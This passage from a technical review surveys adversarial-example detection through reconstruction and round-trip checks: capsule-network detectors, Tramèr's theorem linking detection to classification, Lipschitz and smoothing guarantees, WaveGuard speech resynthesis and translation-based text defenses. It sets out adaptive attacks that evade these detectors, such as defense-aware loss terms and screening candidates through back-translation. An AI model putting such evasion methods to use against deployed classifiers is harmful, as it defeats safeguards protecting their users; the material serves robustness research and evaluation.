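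MagNet's autoencoders were separate from the classifier, but in a capsule network the reconstruction depends on the classification. If an attack makes the network classify a 4 as a 3, the decoder reconstructs the image from the capsule for 3, and the result usually differs from the input more than it would for a clean image.

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, the researchers set the detector to flag 5% of clean images. They attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that takes many small steps while staying within the perturbation budget. On MNIST, 86% of targeted attacks fooled the classifier, and the detector caught essentially all of them. Next they wrote an adaptive version that alternates between a step towards the wrong class and a step that reduces the reconstruction error. They also ran it against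 an ordinary convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers, which they had fitted with the same kind of class-based reconstruction. The undetected rates were much higher:

| Images | Capsules, targeted | Capsules, untargeted | Convolutional, targeted | Convolutional, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 33.7% | 37.9% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, greyscale clothes | 29.8% | 75.5% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
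| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 79.2% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 99.5% |

On images of house numbers, the detector gave almost no protection against an untargeted adaptive attack. This may be partly because it compares images by the Euclidean distance between pixels, which reflects visual similarity less well in colour photographs than in simple grey images. The paper also warns that the method may work poorly on busy scenes, because the capsule for one object is poorly suited to reconstructing everything else in the picture.

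Attacks on the capsule network succeeded far more often when the true and target classes already looked alike, and many of the images that got through had started to look like the target. If an image of a 3 has really become an image of an 8, a classifier that labels it "8" is correct. Frosst and colleagues had reported in 2018 that an attacker typically had to make the image resemble the other class to beat the reconstruction check.

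### Three detectors

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, turned this observation into a goal. They call an attack deflected when the image it produces looks to people like the attacker's target class. Their capsule network has extra capsules for the background, which the decoder uses together with one class capsule. Write f(x) for the predicted class, vⱼ for the vector of class j's capsule, and r(vⱼ) for the image that the decoder draws from it. The system flags an input if any of three detectors does:

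- Global threshold: ‖r(v_f(x)) − x‖₂ > θ
- Local best: argminⱼ ‖r(vⱼ) − x‖₂ ≠ f(x)
- Cycle consistency: f(r(v_f(x))) ≠ f(x)

The global threshold detector, the earlier of the two, flags an image that differs too much from the winning capsule's reconstruction. The local best detector has the decoder reconstruct the image from every class capsule, and flags the image if the winning class doesn't give the closest match. If an attack makes the network classify a 4 as a 3, the capsule for 4 may still produce the closer reconstruction.

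The cycle-consistency detector runs the classifier again on the winning capsule's reconstruction and requires the same class. When the network mistakes a 4 for a 3, the reconstruction from the capsule for 3 is often blurry or still resembles a 4, and the classifier may then classify it as a 4. This condition is looser than CycleGAN's because only the class, not the pixels, has to match after the round trip. MagNet had made a similar comparison, but Qin and colleagues also added a small penalty during training whenever the reconstruction's class differed from the input's. In a network trained without the penalty, this detector wrongly flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

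### The defense-aware attack

Qin and colleagues then attacked their own system with full knowledge of it. Each step of the attack first moves the pixels towards the target class t, as PGD does. It then moves them to reduce a second quantity, with one term for each detector:

- α₁‖r(vₜ) − x′‖₂ − α₂A(x′) + α₃C(x′)

Here x′ is the attacked image, and the first term is its distance from the target capsule's reconstruction. A(x′) is its average distance from the other classes' reconstructions, which the attacker wants to be large. C(x′) is small when the classifier also assigns the target capsule's reconstruction to t. The attack clips the result to the budget and repeats this 200 times.

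The attack worked best with α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0 and α₃ = 20, settings that include no direct attempt to fool the local best detector. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because all the reconstructions share the background capsules, which makes it difficult to improve one reconstruction while spoiling the others.

They compared their system on CIFAR-10 with a detector based on a statistical test and one based on a trained classifier. With a budget of 8/255 for the PGD attacks and a false positive rate of 5%, the undetected rates were:

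| Detector | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Defense-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 0.1% | 97.8% |
| Trained classifier | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| Three capsule detectors | 4.6% | 28.9% |

Roughly 49 points of the drop from about 98% to 28.9% came from a classifier that was hard to attack, and only about 20 from the detectors. In the two rival systems, nearly every attempt fooled the classifier. Ordinary PGD fooled the capsule network only 49.3% of the time, and the defense-aware attack 46.8%. About 62% of the defense-aware attacks that fooled the network also passed all three detectors.

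The capsule classifier may have been robust, or the attack may have been poor. Qin and colleagues found that the attack's success rate had almost levelled off after 200 steps, and that it reached 100% when they raised the budget above 50/255, which Defense-GAN's evaluation had failed to show. These checks rule out a badly broken attack, but not a mediocre one. Qin and colleagues had also designed the attack themselves, while the figures for rival defenses came from another team's paper. Tramèr and colleagues found in the same year that designers' attacks on their own defenses were often too weak.

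In a capsule network, lower-level capsules cast votes for each class, and a procedure called routing repeatedly adjusts the weight of each vote. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) conjectured that routing obscures the gradients an attacker needs, so they skipped the routing and attacked the average vote directly. This lowered a CIFAR-10 capsule network's accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 4.8%. A comparable convolutional network scored 0%, so the capsule network retained only a small advantage.

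They also combined this method with the adaptive attack on the earlier detector, which used a single global threshold. On Fashion-MNIST, at a false positive rate of 5%, the capsule network's undetected rate for untargeted attacks rose from 78.2% to 86.1%. The convolutional network with class-based reconstruction had an undetected rate of 81.2% under its own adaptive attack, so the capsule network no longer looked safer. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, reached a similar conclusion about other kinds of robustness, such as coping with overlapping digits.

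Neither result refutes the 28.9% figure, since Gu, Wu and Tresp did not test the system with three detectors. The system's network for house numbers also used only one round of routing, which probably leaves less for their method to bypass. The system is also not among the 14 detectors whose claims *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) tests for plausibility. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the protection the system gave in 2020, because a better attack could only raise the undetected rate.

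### Does passing the check change what the image shows?

To find out whether their system deflected attacks, Qin and colleagues paid people online to label 1,500 images of house numbers. Five people labelled each image, with no time limit. Some images were clean, some were attacks that had fooled the capsule network and passed its detectors, and some were attacks that had fooled a convolutional network with no detector. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255.

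People read 69.7% of the undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network as the attacker's target digit, compared with 14.3% of the successful black-box attacks on the convolutional network. These percentages are for images that all five people labelled the same way, and the paper is unclear about how it counted images they disagreed on. Even so, the difference is too big to dismiss and supports the claim that many of the undetected attacks were no longer attacks in any useful sense.

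There is a reason to expect some deflection. To pass the global threshold, the attacked image x′ = x + δ must lie within θ of the picture drawn from the target capsule. By the triangle inequality, that picture must then be close to the original image as well:

- ‖r(vₜ) − x‖₂ ≤ θ + ‖δ‖₂

If the decoder could draw only genuine 8s from the capsule for 8, an attacker who wanted the answer "8" would need an image of an 8 within this distance of the original photograph. One might exist if the photograph shows a 3. If it shows a 1, there is probably no such image, and without one the attack would fail.

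The decoder may not be so limited. It is trained on capsule vectors from clean images, and an attacker can push those vectors to values that never occurred in training. The background capsules could also carry part of the digit's shape, giving the decoder more freedom. The cycle-consistency detector is meant to close this gap by requiring the classifier to label the reconstruction an 8 as well. But the attacker already has to fool that classifier on the input, and the attack includes the α₃ term to fool it again on the reconstruction. If the capsule for 8 can produce a reconstruction that people would read as a 1, it contains a hidden code much as CycleGAN's maps did, and the attacker can pass the check without visibly changing the input.

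The experiments suggest that this happens fairly often. The convolutional networks in the earlier study also had reconstruction checks, but attacks that passed them rarely looked like the target class. So the check alone does not produce deflection, which also depends heavily on the network. The human study cannot separate the effect of the check from that of the network, because its convolutional network had neither capsules nor a detector.

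The 69.7% figure also comes from black-box attacks, the weaker kind. The attackers built their images against a substitute network, and at most 37% of those images fooled the real one. An image that fools a network it was not made for may well do so because it contains real features of the target digit. White-box attackers can exploit the peculiarities of the network they are attacking, and Qin and colleagues found less deflection in white-box images.

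On CIFAR-10 the effect was weaker still. Qin and colleagues showed one deflected image per class, but they chose these examples and used a budget of 25/255, about three times the budget in their detection tests. They acknowledged that attacks on CIFAR-10 did not reliably resemble the target class, although the images were much harder to identify than clean ones. Turning a truck into a frog requires much more change than turning one digit into another, which can take only a stroke or two.

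Attacks can change what an image appears to show even when the classifier has no round-trip check. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on attacked images until it was 74% accurate against a strong set of attacks with a budget of 8/255. From a small human study, they estimated that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 69.7%, because it is a share of all attacked images and an image may lose its old label without acquiring the attacker's. But it suggests that deflection comes from classifiers that rely on the same features as people do, and that a reconstruction check is only one possible way to achieve it.

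The share of attacks that escape deflection matters more to a defender than the average. In the human study, about three in ten undetected black-box images did not count as the target digit. An attacker can look at the images before sending them, discard any that have visibly turned into something else, and use one that still looks like the original.

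## What can be proved about detection, 2021–2022

Most of the detectors described so far looked strong until someone designed a better attack. A proof could prevent this, because it would cover every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has thought of yet. Florian Tramèr proved a theorem that applies to any detector of small perturbations and may explain why good ones are so rare. A short calculation gives a guarantee for round-trip checks if small changes to the input cannot move the comparator's score very far.

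### Detecting is about as hard as classifying

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (posted in 2021 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022), Tramèr showed that, ignoring running time, detection is easier than classification by at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, not work out what it really shows.

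Take a detector f that gives each input either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. It is robust on an image x with true label y if it labels x correctly and, for every x̂ within distance ε of x, outputs either y or ⊥. Its robust risk with rejection is the share of images on which it is not robust:

- R(f, ε) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε]

Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector cannot do well by rejecting everything. An ordinary classifier cannot output ⊥, so to avoid an error it must output the correct label y at every point within the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk. Robust risk assumes the worst possible attack on each image, while the undetected rate depends on which attack was run.

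Given a detector with robust risk β at distance ε, Tramèr builds a classifier with robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. It handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it outputs a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and use the label of x′.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂, and the classifier mislabels it. If the wrong label came from x̂ itself, the detector accepted a wrong answer within ε of x. If it came from x′, the detector also accepted a wrong answer within ε of x, by the triangle inequality, because x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂. If the classifier guessed, the detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the clean image x. In every case the detector was not robust on x, so the classifier fails on no more images than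 the detector does.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects x̂ if any input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. A wrong label passes this test only if every input within ε/2 of x̂ shares it, including the point halfway between x̂ and the original input x. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, where a robust classifier gives the right label. The detector also rejects clean images that lie close to a boundary between classes, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

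Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. One or two flipped bits never turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect the error. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest codeword. If two flips turn 000 into 110, the nearest codeword is 111, which is wrong. In Tramèr's proof, clean images correspond to codewords, and the attacker's changes correspond to flipped bits.

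The constructed classifier is far too slow to use, since step 2 requires searching a huge space of images and checking candidates with a neural network. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on attacked images classify attacked versions of their training images perfectly but fail on attacked versions of new images. If data is the main limit, a slow classifier with record-breaking robustness should surprise us almost as much as a fast one.

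This is the weakest step in the argument, and Tramèr presents it as a judgement rather than a theorem. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task on which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who keeps computing after the input arrives can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model trained on the same budget. But they designed the task for this purpose, and it is very unlike labelling photographs. They also cite a 2022 evaluation of defenses that do extra computation on each input, in which none of the defenses improved on ordinary robust classifiers.

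### Testing published claims

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two imaginary defenses for CIFAR-10: a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at a budget of 4/255, and a detector with the same claimed accuracy at 8/255. The classifier's claim would have met immediate disbelief in 2021, because the best known result at 4/255 without extra training data was about 79%. By the theorem, the detector's claim implies the classifier's, even though the detector's sounds more plausible.

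The record has since risen. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of strong attacks on every model, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 but not at 4/255. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reached 75.28% at 8/255 by suppressing small variations in a trained network's features, passing the 73.71% set by Bartoldson and colleagues. That model was still first when Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, so its accuracy at 4/255 must be between 75.28% and 93.6%, which makes a claim of 90% there less outlandish than it was. The equivalent warning sign today would be a claim of 90% robust detection at 16/255, which would imply 90% robust classification at 8/255, about 15 points above the record.

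Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Few of them came with a figure for robust risk, so he estimated one from the error rates that their designers did report:

- robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images)

The formula may count the same image twice and so understate the designers' claims. Even so, the results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at half the budget. One detector had an implied accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, while the best classifier at 1.45 reached 30%. The designers of another tried adaptive attacks on handwritten digits with a budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different one. No detector could have reached the 74% accuracy their results implied at that budget.

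Not every gap was so wide, and one detector beat the best classifier by only 7% to 5%. Most of the designers had also tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treated their results as claims about the worst case, which some of them might not have endorsed. His survey is strongest as a demonstration that such results cannot be worst-case figures. The other two detectors passed his test, but this doesn't prove their claims, because a claim can be modest enough to pass and still be false.

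The capsule system of Qin and colleagues would pass too. Its undetected rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 28.9%, so its robust accuracy with rejection was at most 71.1%. That is below the 79% that classifiers had reached at 4/255, so the figure is believable.

Certified defenses offer a cleaner comparison, because each comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the outcome. Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, whose network can assign an input to an extra "abstain" class:

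| Detector's budget on CIFAR-10 | Certified classifier at half the budget | Certified detector at the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 39% | 37% |
| 16/255 | 33% | 32% |

The detector runs fast and came within two points of what the theorem predicts from the classifier. But two pairs of numbers are weak evidence for a general rule, and extra computation can help with certificates, since checking every nearby image one by one would certify any robust classifier. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, later got better results with several abstain classes, but had to add a penalty during training to make the network use all of them.

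A certificate can be used as a detector that accepts an input if its label is provably stable and rejects it otherwise. This is a practical version of Tramèr's second construction, and it works for images on which the classifier was already robust. It may fail on other images, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, because an attacked image can lie far inside the wrong class's region, where its wrong label is stable and earns a certificate. In their extreme example, a classifier that outputs the same class for everything would certify every input.

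### The margin guarantee

Tramèr's theorem treats a detector as a black box, but the internal structure of a round-trip check allows a more specific guarantee, which is simple to derive.

Because the regenerator works only from the intermediate t and perhaps some random numbers r, fixing t and r also fixes the regenerated picture G(t, r). An attacker who has already obtained the wrong caption can then move the score only by changing what the comparator makes of the input itself. Suppose that for any fixed picture x′ the comparator satisfies

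- |S(x + δ, x′) − S(x, x′)| ≤ L‖δ‖

The number L, called a Lipschitz constant, is the most that the score can change per unit of perturbation. If an attack of size at most ε produces the wrong caption t, the check computes a score of at most S(x, G(t, r)) + Lε. The check therefore flags every attack within ε that produces a wrong caption, as long as

- S(x, G(t, r)) < τ − Lε for every wrong t

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out a theorem of the same form that robust classifiers rely on. In this theorem, the margin is the gap between the two highest class scores.

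Suppose pictures drawn from wrong captions score at most 0.40 against the clean photograph, the threshold τ is 0.55, and the attacker may change the photograph by a Euclidean distance of up to 2. The attacker has to raise the score by 0.15, so the guarantee holds if L is below 0.15 / 2 = 0.075. With L = 0.05, an attack can reach at most 0.50, so the check flags it. With L = 0.10, an attack might reach 0.60 and pass.

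A Euclidean distance of 2 is slightly more than the 8/255 budget allows on a CIFAR-10 image. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74. The same change to a 224 by 224 colour photograph gives 12.2, and L would have to be below about 0.012.

The guarantee depends on the comparator and on how poorly incorrect captions score. It does not require a robust captioner, and it holds even if an attacker has complete control over the caption. If the comparator is fragile, the check has no guarantee, however good its image generator is.

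The defender never sees the clean photograph, so the guarantee may be more useful in reverse. If an input passes, the regenerated picture would have scored at least τ − Lε against the original, whatever the attacker did. In the example with L = 0.05, that is 0.45. A caption with that score is not necessarily true. "A wolf" may well score 0.60 on a photograph of a dog, and then the condition fails even with no perturbation. It also fails if the captioner and generator share a private code, since relabelling can give false captions perfect scores.

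If the generator is random, the condition may hold for most draws but not all. Suppose a wrong caption's picture scores too high in 1% of draws. A single attack then has at most a 1% chance of passing, provided the defender draws fresh random numbers each time. An attacker who can submit the same image 100 times has up to a 63% chance of getting it through at least once.

The margin condition is at least as hard to meet as Tramèr's theorem suggests. Suppose a task has a short list of labels, and the right label's picture scores at least τ on the clean image while every wrong label's picture scores below τ − Lε. A defender could then skip the forward model, generate a picture for each label and choose the label whose picture scores highest. An attack of size ε/2 would leave the right label's score at τ − Lε/2 or higher and every wrong label's score below that level. This classifier is therefore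 robust at ε/2, and it needs only one generated picture per label instead of the impractically long search in Tramèr's construction. So a comparator good enough to guarantee detection would also solve much of robust classification, which a decade of research has not done.

### Where a bound on the comparator could come from

Ordinary comparators offer no useful bound. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, an image-similarity measure that combines embeddings from three networks and agrees closely with human judgement. Perturbations of Euclidean size 1 moved photographs an average of about 0.6 in cosine distance from their unaltered copies. That implies an L of at least 0.6, eight times the limit in the example.

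They then built a comparator with a proven L of 1. By design, the output of each layer in its network never moves further than the input, and the final embeddings have length 1. The cosine similarity to a fixed picture is then a dot product with a vector of length 1, which cannot change by more than the embedding moves. The comparator runs once per image, with no sampling, but it is less accurate than DreamSim at predicting which of two variations people found closer to a reference image. It matched their choice 85.6% of the time, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. Under attacks of size 2, its agreement fell to 72.2% and DreamSim's to 0.9%.

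With L = 1, the margin of 0.15 protects against perturbations of up to 0.15, not 2. The comparator's true sensitivity may be much lower than L. The same attack of size 1 barely reduced the similarity between photographs and their own unaltered copies. That test somewhat understates the comparator's sensitivity, because cosine similarity changes slowly near its peak, where images are identical, whereas a round-trip check compares the input with a different picture. Larger networks of this kind might judge likeness better, and *LipNeXt* (2026) describes classifiers with built-in bounds and up to a billion parameters.

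Randomized smoothing works with any existing network. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the results, so that a small perturbation is lost among much larger random changes. Let S̄ be the average similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, when the noise has standard deviation σ. Then

- S̄(x + δ, x′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(x, x′)) + ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Take the same example and assume that averaging leaves the cosine similarities at 0.40 and 0.55, which become 0.70 and 0.775 after rescaling. With σ = 0.5, already heavy noise for pixels that run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers perturbations up to about 0.12. To cover a distance of 2, σ would have to be about 8.7, which would bury the photograph completely.

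*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied smoothing to CLIP and two similar image encoders, the kind of network that many comparators use. It certifies that an attacked image's smoothed embedding keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the clean one. Adding small denoising networks raised the average certified distance from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP and from 0.13 to 0.51 for the best encoder. Computing these figures required 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

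A similarity of 0.5 is much too weak for a round-trip check, though, because it allows the embedding to turn by 60 degrees, enough to raise a wrong caption's score from 0.40 to 0.99. To keep that score below 0.55, the embedding must turn by less than 10 degrees, which requires a similarity of at least about 0.985. Even before any attack, the best encoder's average certificate corresponds to a similarity of roughly 0.91.

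The certificates are cautious, and real protection seems to extend several times further than they guarantee. In the same experiments, attacks of size 2 left at least 97% of images above 0.5 for the two better encoders. A strong attack of size 8 left 5% or fewer above 0.5, so the protection does not seem to extend to the size of 12.2 that an attacker may have on an ordinary photograph.

Kumar and Goldstein's *Center Smoothing* (2021) adapts randomized smoothing to outputs that cannot be averaged. The method runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, chooses the output with the smallest median distance to the others, and bounds how far an attack can move that choice. It works with almost any distance measure, but the bound is three times the radius of a ball that contains most of the outputs, and it is looser still for measures such as cosine distance that satisfy the triangle inequality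 only approximately.

In a round-trip check, only the comparator needs smoothing. The captioner and the generator run once, and the defender embeds thousands of noisy copies of the input, which takes far less compute than generating thousands of images. That is still a lot of compute to use on every input when most are clean. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a way to reduce it for classifiers. Standard smoothing took 2,000 runs per image and certified 70% of ImageNet photographs against perturbations of 0.14. The paper's substitute took 51 runs, only one of them for the certificate, and certified 56%.

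The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. Averaged over future images, an attacker can get a changed prediction approved at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the clean images resemble those used to tune the method. An attacker who can choose which image to alter may pick one on which the check fails, so the guarantee is better suited to systems where users supply the images than to those where attackers do.

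Other methods trace the range of possible values through each layer of a network. According to Cullen and colleagues, these methods take too much time and memory to be practical for complex models. Networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they restrict the design and often certify smaller distances.

### Open-ended outputs and unlimited changes

Tramèr's theorem assumes that each input has one right label from a fixed list, but a photograph has many acceptable captions. The step from detector to classifier still works if one replaces "the right label" with "an acceptable caption" throughout the proof. However, captioning has no equivalent of a robust accuracy record against which to judge a surprising claim. The step from classifier to detector fails because that detector rejects an input when a nearby input gets a different answer, and "a dog on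 a lawn" and "a puppy in a garden" differ without either being wrong. Gluch and colleagues met the same obstacle. They proved that, when attackers and defenders differ enough in computing power, every learnable classification task has either an attack that beats all defenders or a defense that beats all attackers. Their proof requires unique labels. With a smaller difference in computing power, they found a task with many valid answers that has neither such an attack nor such a defense.

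The margin guarantee is similarly hard to apply to text because it requires every wrong t to score badly. With ten labels, a designer can generate an image for each and check the scores. Nobody can do that for every possible paragraph, including nonsense strings that happen to make the generator draw a dog. A designer can still test a particular caption that an attacker might want, such as "a red bus", and obtain a guarantee for that caption alone.

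Both results also need a limit on distance. In the margin guarantee, Lε grows with the budget until no caption scores low enough. Tramèr's proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which rules out some realistic attacks even when they have a size limit. For example, an attacker may be allowed to cover one small square of a photograph with anything. Two such changes in opposite corners are each small, but a single square containing both would have to cover the whole picture. Limits on pixel distance also describe slight rotations badly, because rotating a photograph changes nearly every pixel but leaves its content alone. And a malicious prompt written from scratch for a language model has no clean original from which to measure distance.

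## Resynthesized speech, translation and paraphrase, 2021–2023

After the failures with images, round-trip checks looked more promising for speech and text. An attack on a speech recognizer adds faint noise that works only with an exact waveform, and an attack on a text classifier often depends on one or two words. Resynthesizing the speech or rewording the text replaces those details but should preserve the meaning a person would understand. Adaptive attacks are also harder on text, because an attacker can shift a pixel slightly in whatever direction helps but can change a word only by replacing it with another.

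### Rebuilding speech

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, rebuilt each recording from a compressed version and checked whether a speech recognizer still heard the same words. If C is the recognizer and g is the round trip, WaveGuard flags a recording x when

- CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > τ

The character error rate (CER) is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer transcript.

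The researchers tried five round trips. Three were simple: rounding each sample of the waveform to 6 bits, lowering the sampling rate and interpolating, and damping high and low frequencies. The other two used representations based on human hearing or speech. A mel spectrogram records how loud the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as the ear separates pitches. It omits the phase, meaning the position of each wave in its cycle, so the regenerator has to estimate it. Linear predictive coding (LPC) models the vocal tract. It cuts the recording into 25-millisecond windows and describes each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 before it, plus a remainder:

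- x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + … + a₂₀x(n−20) + e(n)

LPC keeps only the weights, which carry the phonetic content, and the regenerator uses random noise as the remainder.

Nearly all the round trips worked against attackers unaware of the check. On 100 recordings, the mel and LPC versions classified every example correctly for three targeted attacks, which try to make the recognizer output a chosen phrase. The recognizer transcribed one attacked recording as "hey google", but after most of the round trips it output the speaker's real words, "this is no place for you". Accuracy was lower, at 92% for mel and 83% for LPC, against a single noise track that garbles any recording it is added to, because garbled words differ less from the original than a new phrase does. Hussain and colleagues also reported very high detection of two of the targeted attacks with no false alarms. But finding no false alarms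 in 100 clean recordings is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would be far too high for a voice assistant that is rarely attacked.

They then attacked their own system with full knowledge of it. For a target phrase t*, the attacker minimises

- ℓ(x + δ, t*) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t*)

where ℓ measures how far the recognizer is from outputting t*. No sample may change by more than a budget ε, and the attack cuts the budget by a fifth each time both transcripts match the target. The simplest form of BPDA, which ignores g when computing the gradient, was enough to beat rounding and filtering. It failed on mel and LPC, so the researchers wrote versions of both that yield usable gradients.

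The table gives the results on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that an attacked recording looks more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Round trip | Budget | Average largest change | Loudness relative to the speech | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
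| Rounding | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| Mel | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| Mel | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 |
| Mel | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |

The attacks that defeated mel and LPC needed changes about 30 and 27 times as large, respectively, as an attack on the bare recognizer. These changes were plainly audible compared with the background noise in a quiet room, which is about 31 dB below a person talking. Hussain and colleagues suggest that speech is harder to attack in this way because the recognizer has to produce the whole target phrase, step by step, from both versions of the recording, whereas an image attack only has to produce a single wrong label for both versions of the image.

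This result is better than the image purifiers achieved, but it has weaknesses. Hussain and colleagues call a defense completely broken only when its AUC is 0.5 or less, but LPC's accuracy had already fallen to 72.5% at a budget of 1,000. They also designed the attack themselves. Attackers may also be able to use audible noise without being noticed, since other researchers have hidden commands for voice assistants in music. On the other hand, the attacker in the LPC test had the advantage of knowing the exact random noise that the regenerator would use.

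### Translating a review and back

A typical attack on a text classifier finds the words that most affect the answer, for example by deleting each in turn, then tries near-synonyms for those words until the answer changes. Translating the sentence into another language and back will often replace the crucial synonym with another word.

Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, ran six attacks on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, then translated the resulting reviews into Spanish, German and French and back. On average, over 66% of the adversarial examples stopped working after at least one of the three round trips. That figure applies to a defender who tries all three languages and treats any change in the classifier's answer as suspicious. With only one language, about half of the examples from TextFooler, the attack that translation disrupted most,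 still worked. Bhandari and Chen did not measure the false positive rate, which is how often translation changes the classifier's answer on unaltered reviews.

The countermeasure adds one step to an existing attack. The attacker translates every candidate sentence into each chosen language and back, runs the classifier on the results, and discards the candidate if translation has restored the correct label. The remaining candidates then go through the attack's usual tests for similarity to the original. The added step requires only a translation program and the classifier's outputs, not gradients. Every example the attack produces still fools the classifier after round-trip translation through the chosen languages.

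The extra condition makes examples harder to find. With up to 40 replacements per word, three modified attacks succeeded on 60% to 75% of the cases where the original attacks had succeeded, and a higher limit produced more successes. The modified attacks also usually changed more words. On film reviews, the share of words changed rose from 5% to 12% for one attack and from 16% to 19% for TextFooler.

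Keeping the language secret helps a defender only to a limited extent, as with MagNet's secret autoencoders. Bhandari and Chen screened TextFooler's candidates with two of the languages and tested them on the third. Between 67% and 74% survived, compared with about 51% without screening.

Some of the examples that survive the round trip may not be errors. In one review, the modified attack changed "irresistible, languid romanticism" to "inexorable, crooning melodrama", which switched the classifier's answer from positive to negative. A person might well agree that the new wording is less complimentary. As with the deflected attacks on capsule networks, the easiest way to survive the round trip may be to change the input's meaning.

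### Changed meaning and changed answer

A round trip on text can produce two different warning signs. With x′ for the regenerated text and f for the protected model, they are:

- Changed meaning: S(x, x′) < τ
- Changed answer: f(x) ≠ f(x′)

One of Bhandari and Chen's examples shows why the difference matters:

| Version | Text | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Exceptionally well acted by Diane Lane and Richard Gere" | Positive |
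| Attacked | "Exceptionally opportune acted by Diane Lane and Richard Gere" | Negative |
| Attacked, then translated and back | "exceptionally timely performed by Diane Lane and Richard Gere" | Positive |

"Timely" means roughly the same as "opportune", so comparing the meanings of the last two sentences would not reveal the attack. But the classifier's output changes between them, which does reveal it. The attack caused an error in the classifier but not in the translator.

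Comparing the meaning of an input with that of its regenerated version can expose errors made during the round trip, but not errors another model makes about the same input. A captioner's mistake shows up in the regenerated picture because the captioner is the forward model. The sentiment classifier is not part of the translation, so its mistake does not affect the regenerated text.

If the translator itself is under attack, a change of meaning is the right sign to look for, but it doesn't show which translator failed. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Chinese sentence in which someone has replaced "huge" with "light". The forward translation into English is good, but the backward translation into Chinese is poor, so the mismatch wrongly suggests that the forward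 translator failed. Lai and colleagues therefore add a second round trip that starts from the English, using the backward translator first and then the forward one. They blame the forward translator only if the altered sentence loses much more meaning than the unaltered one on the first trip but not on the second. Even this isn't conclusive, because the two translators' errors can cancel out.

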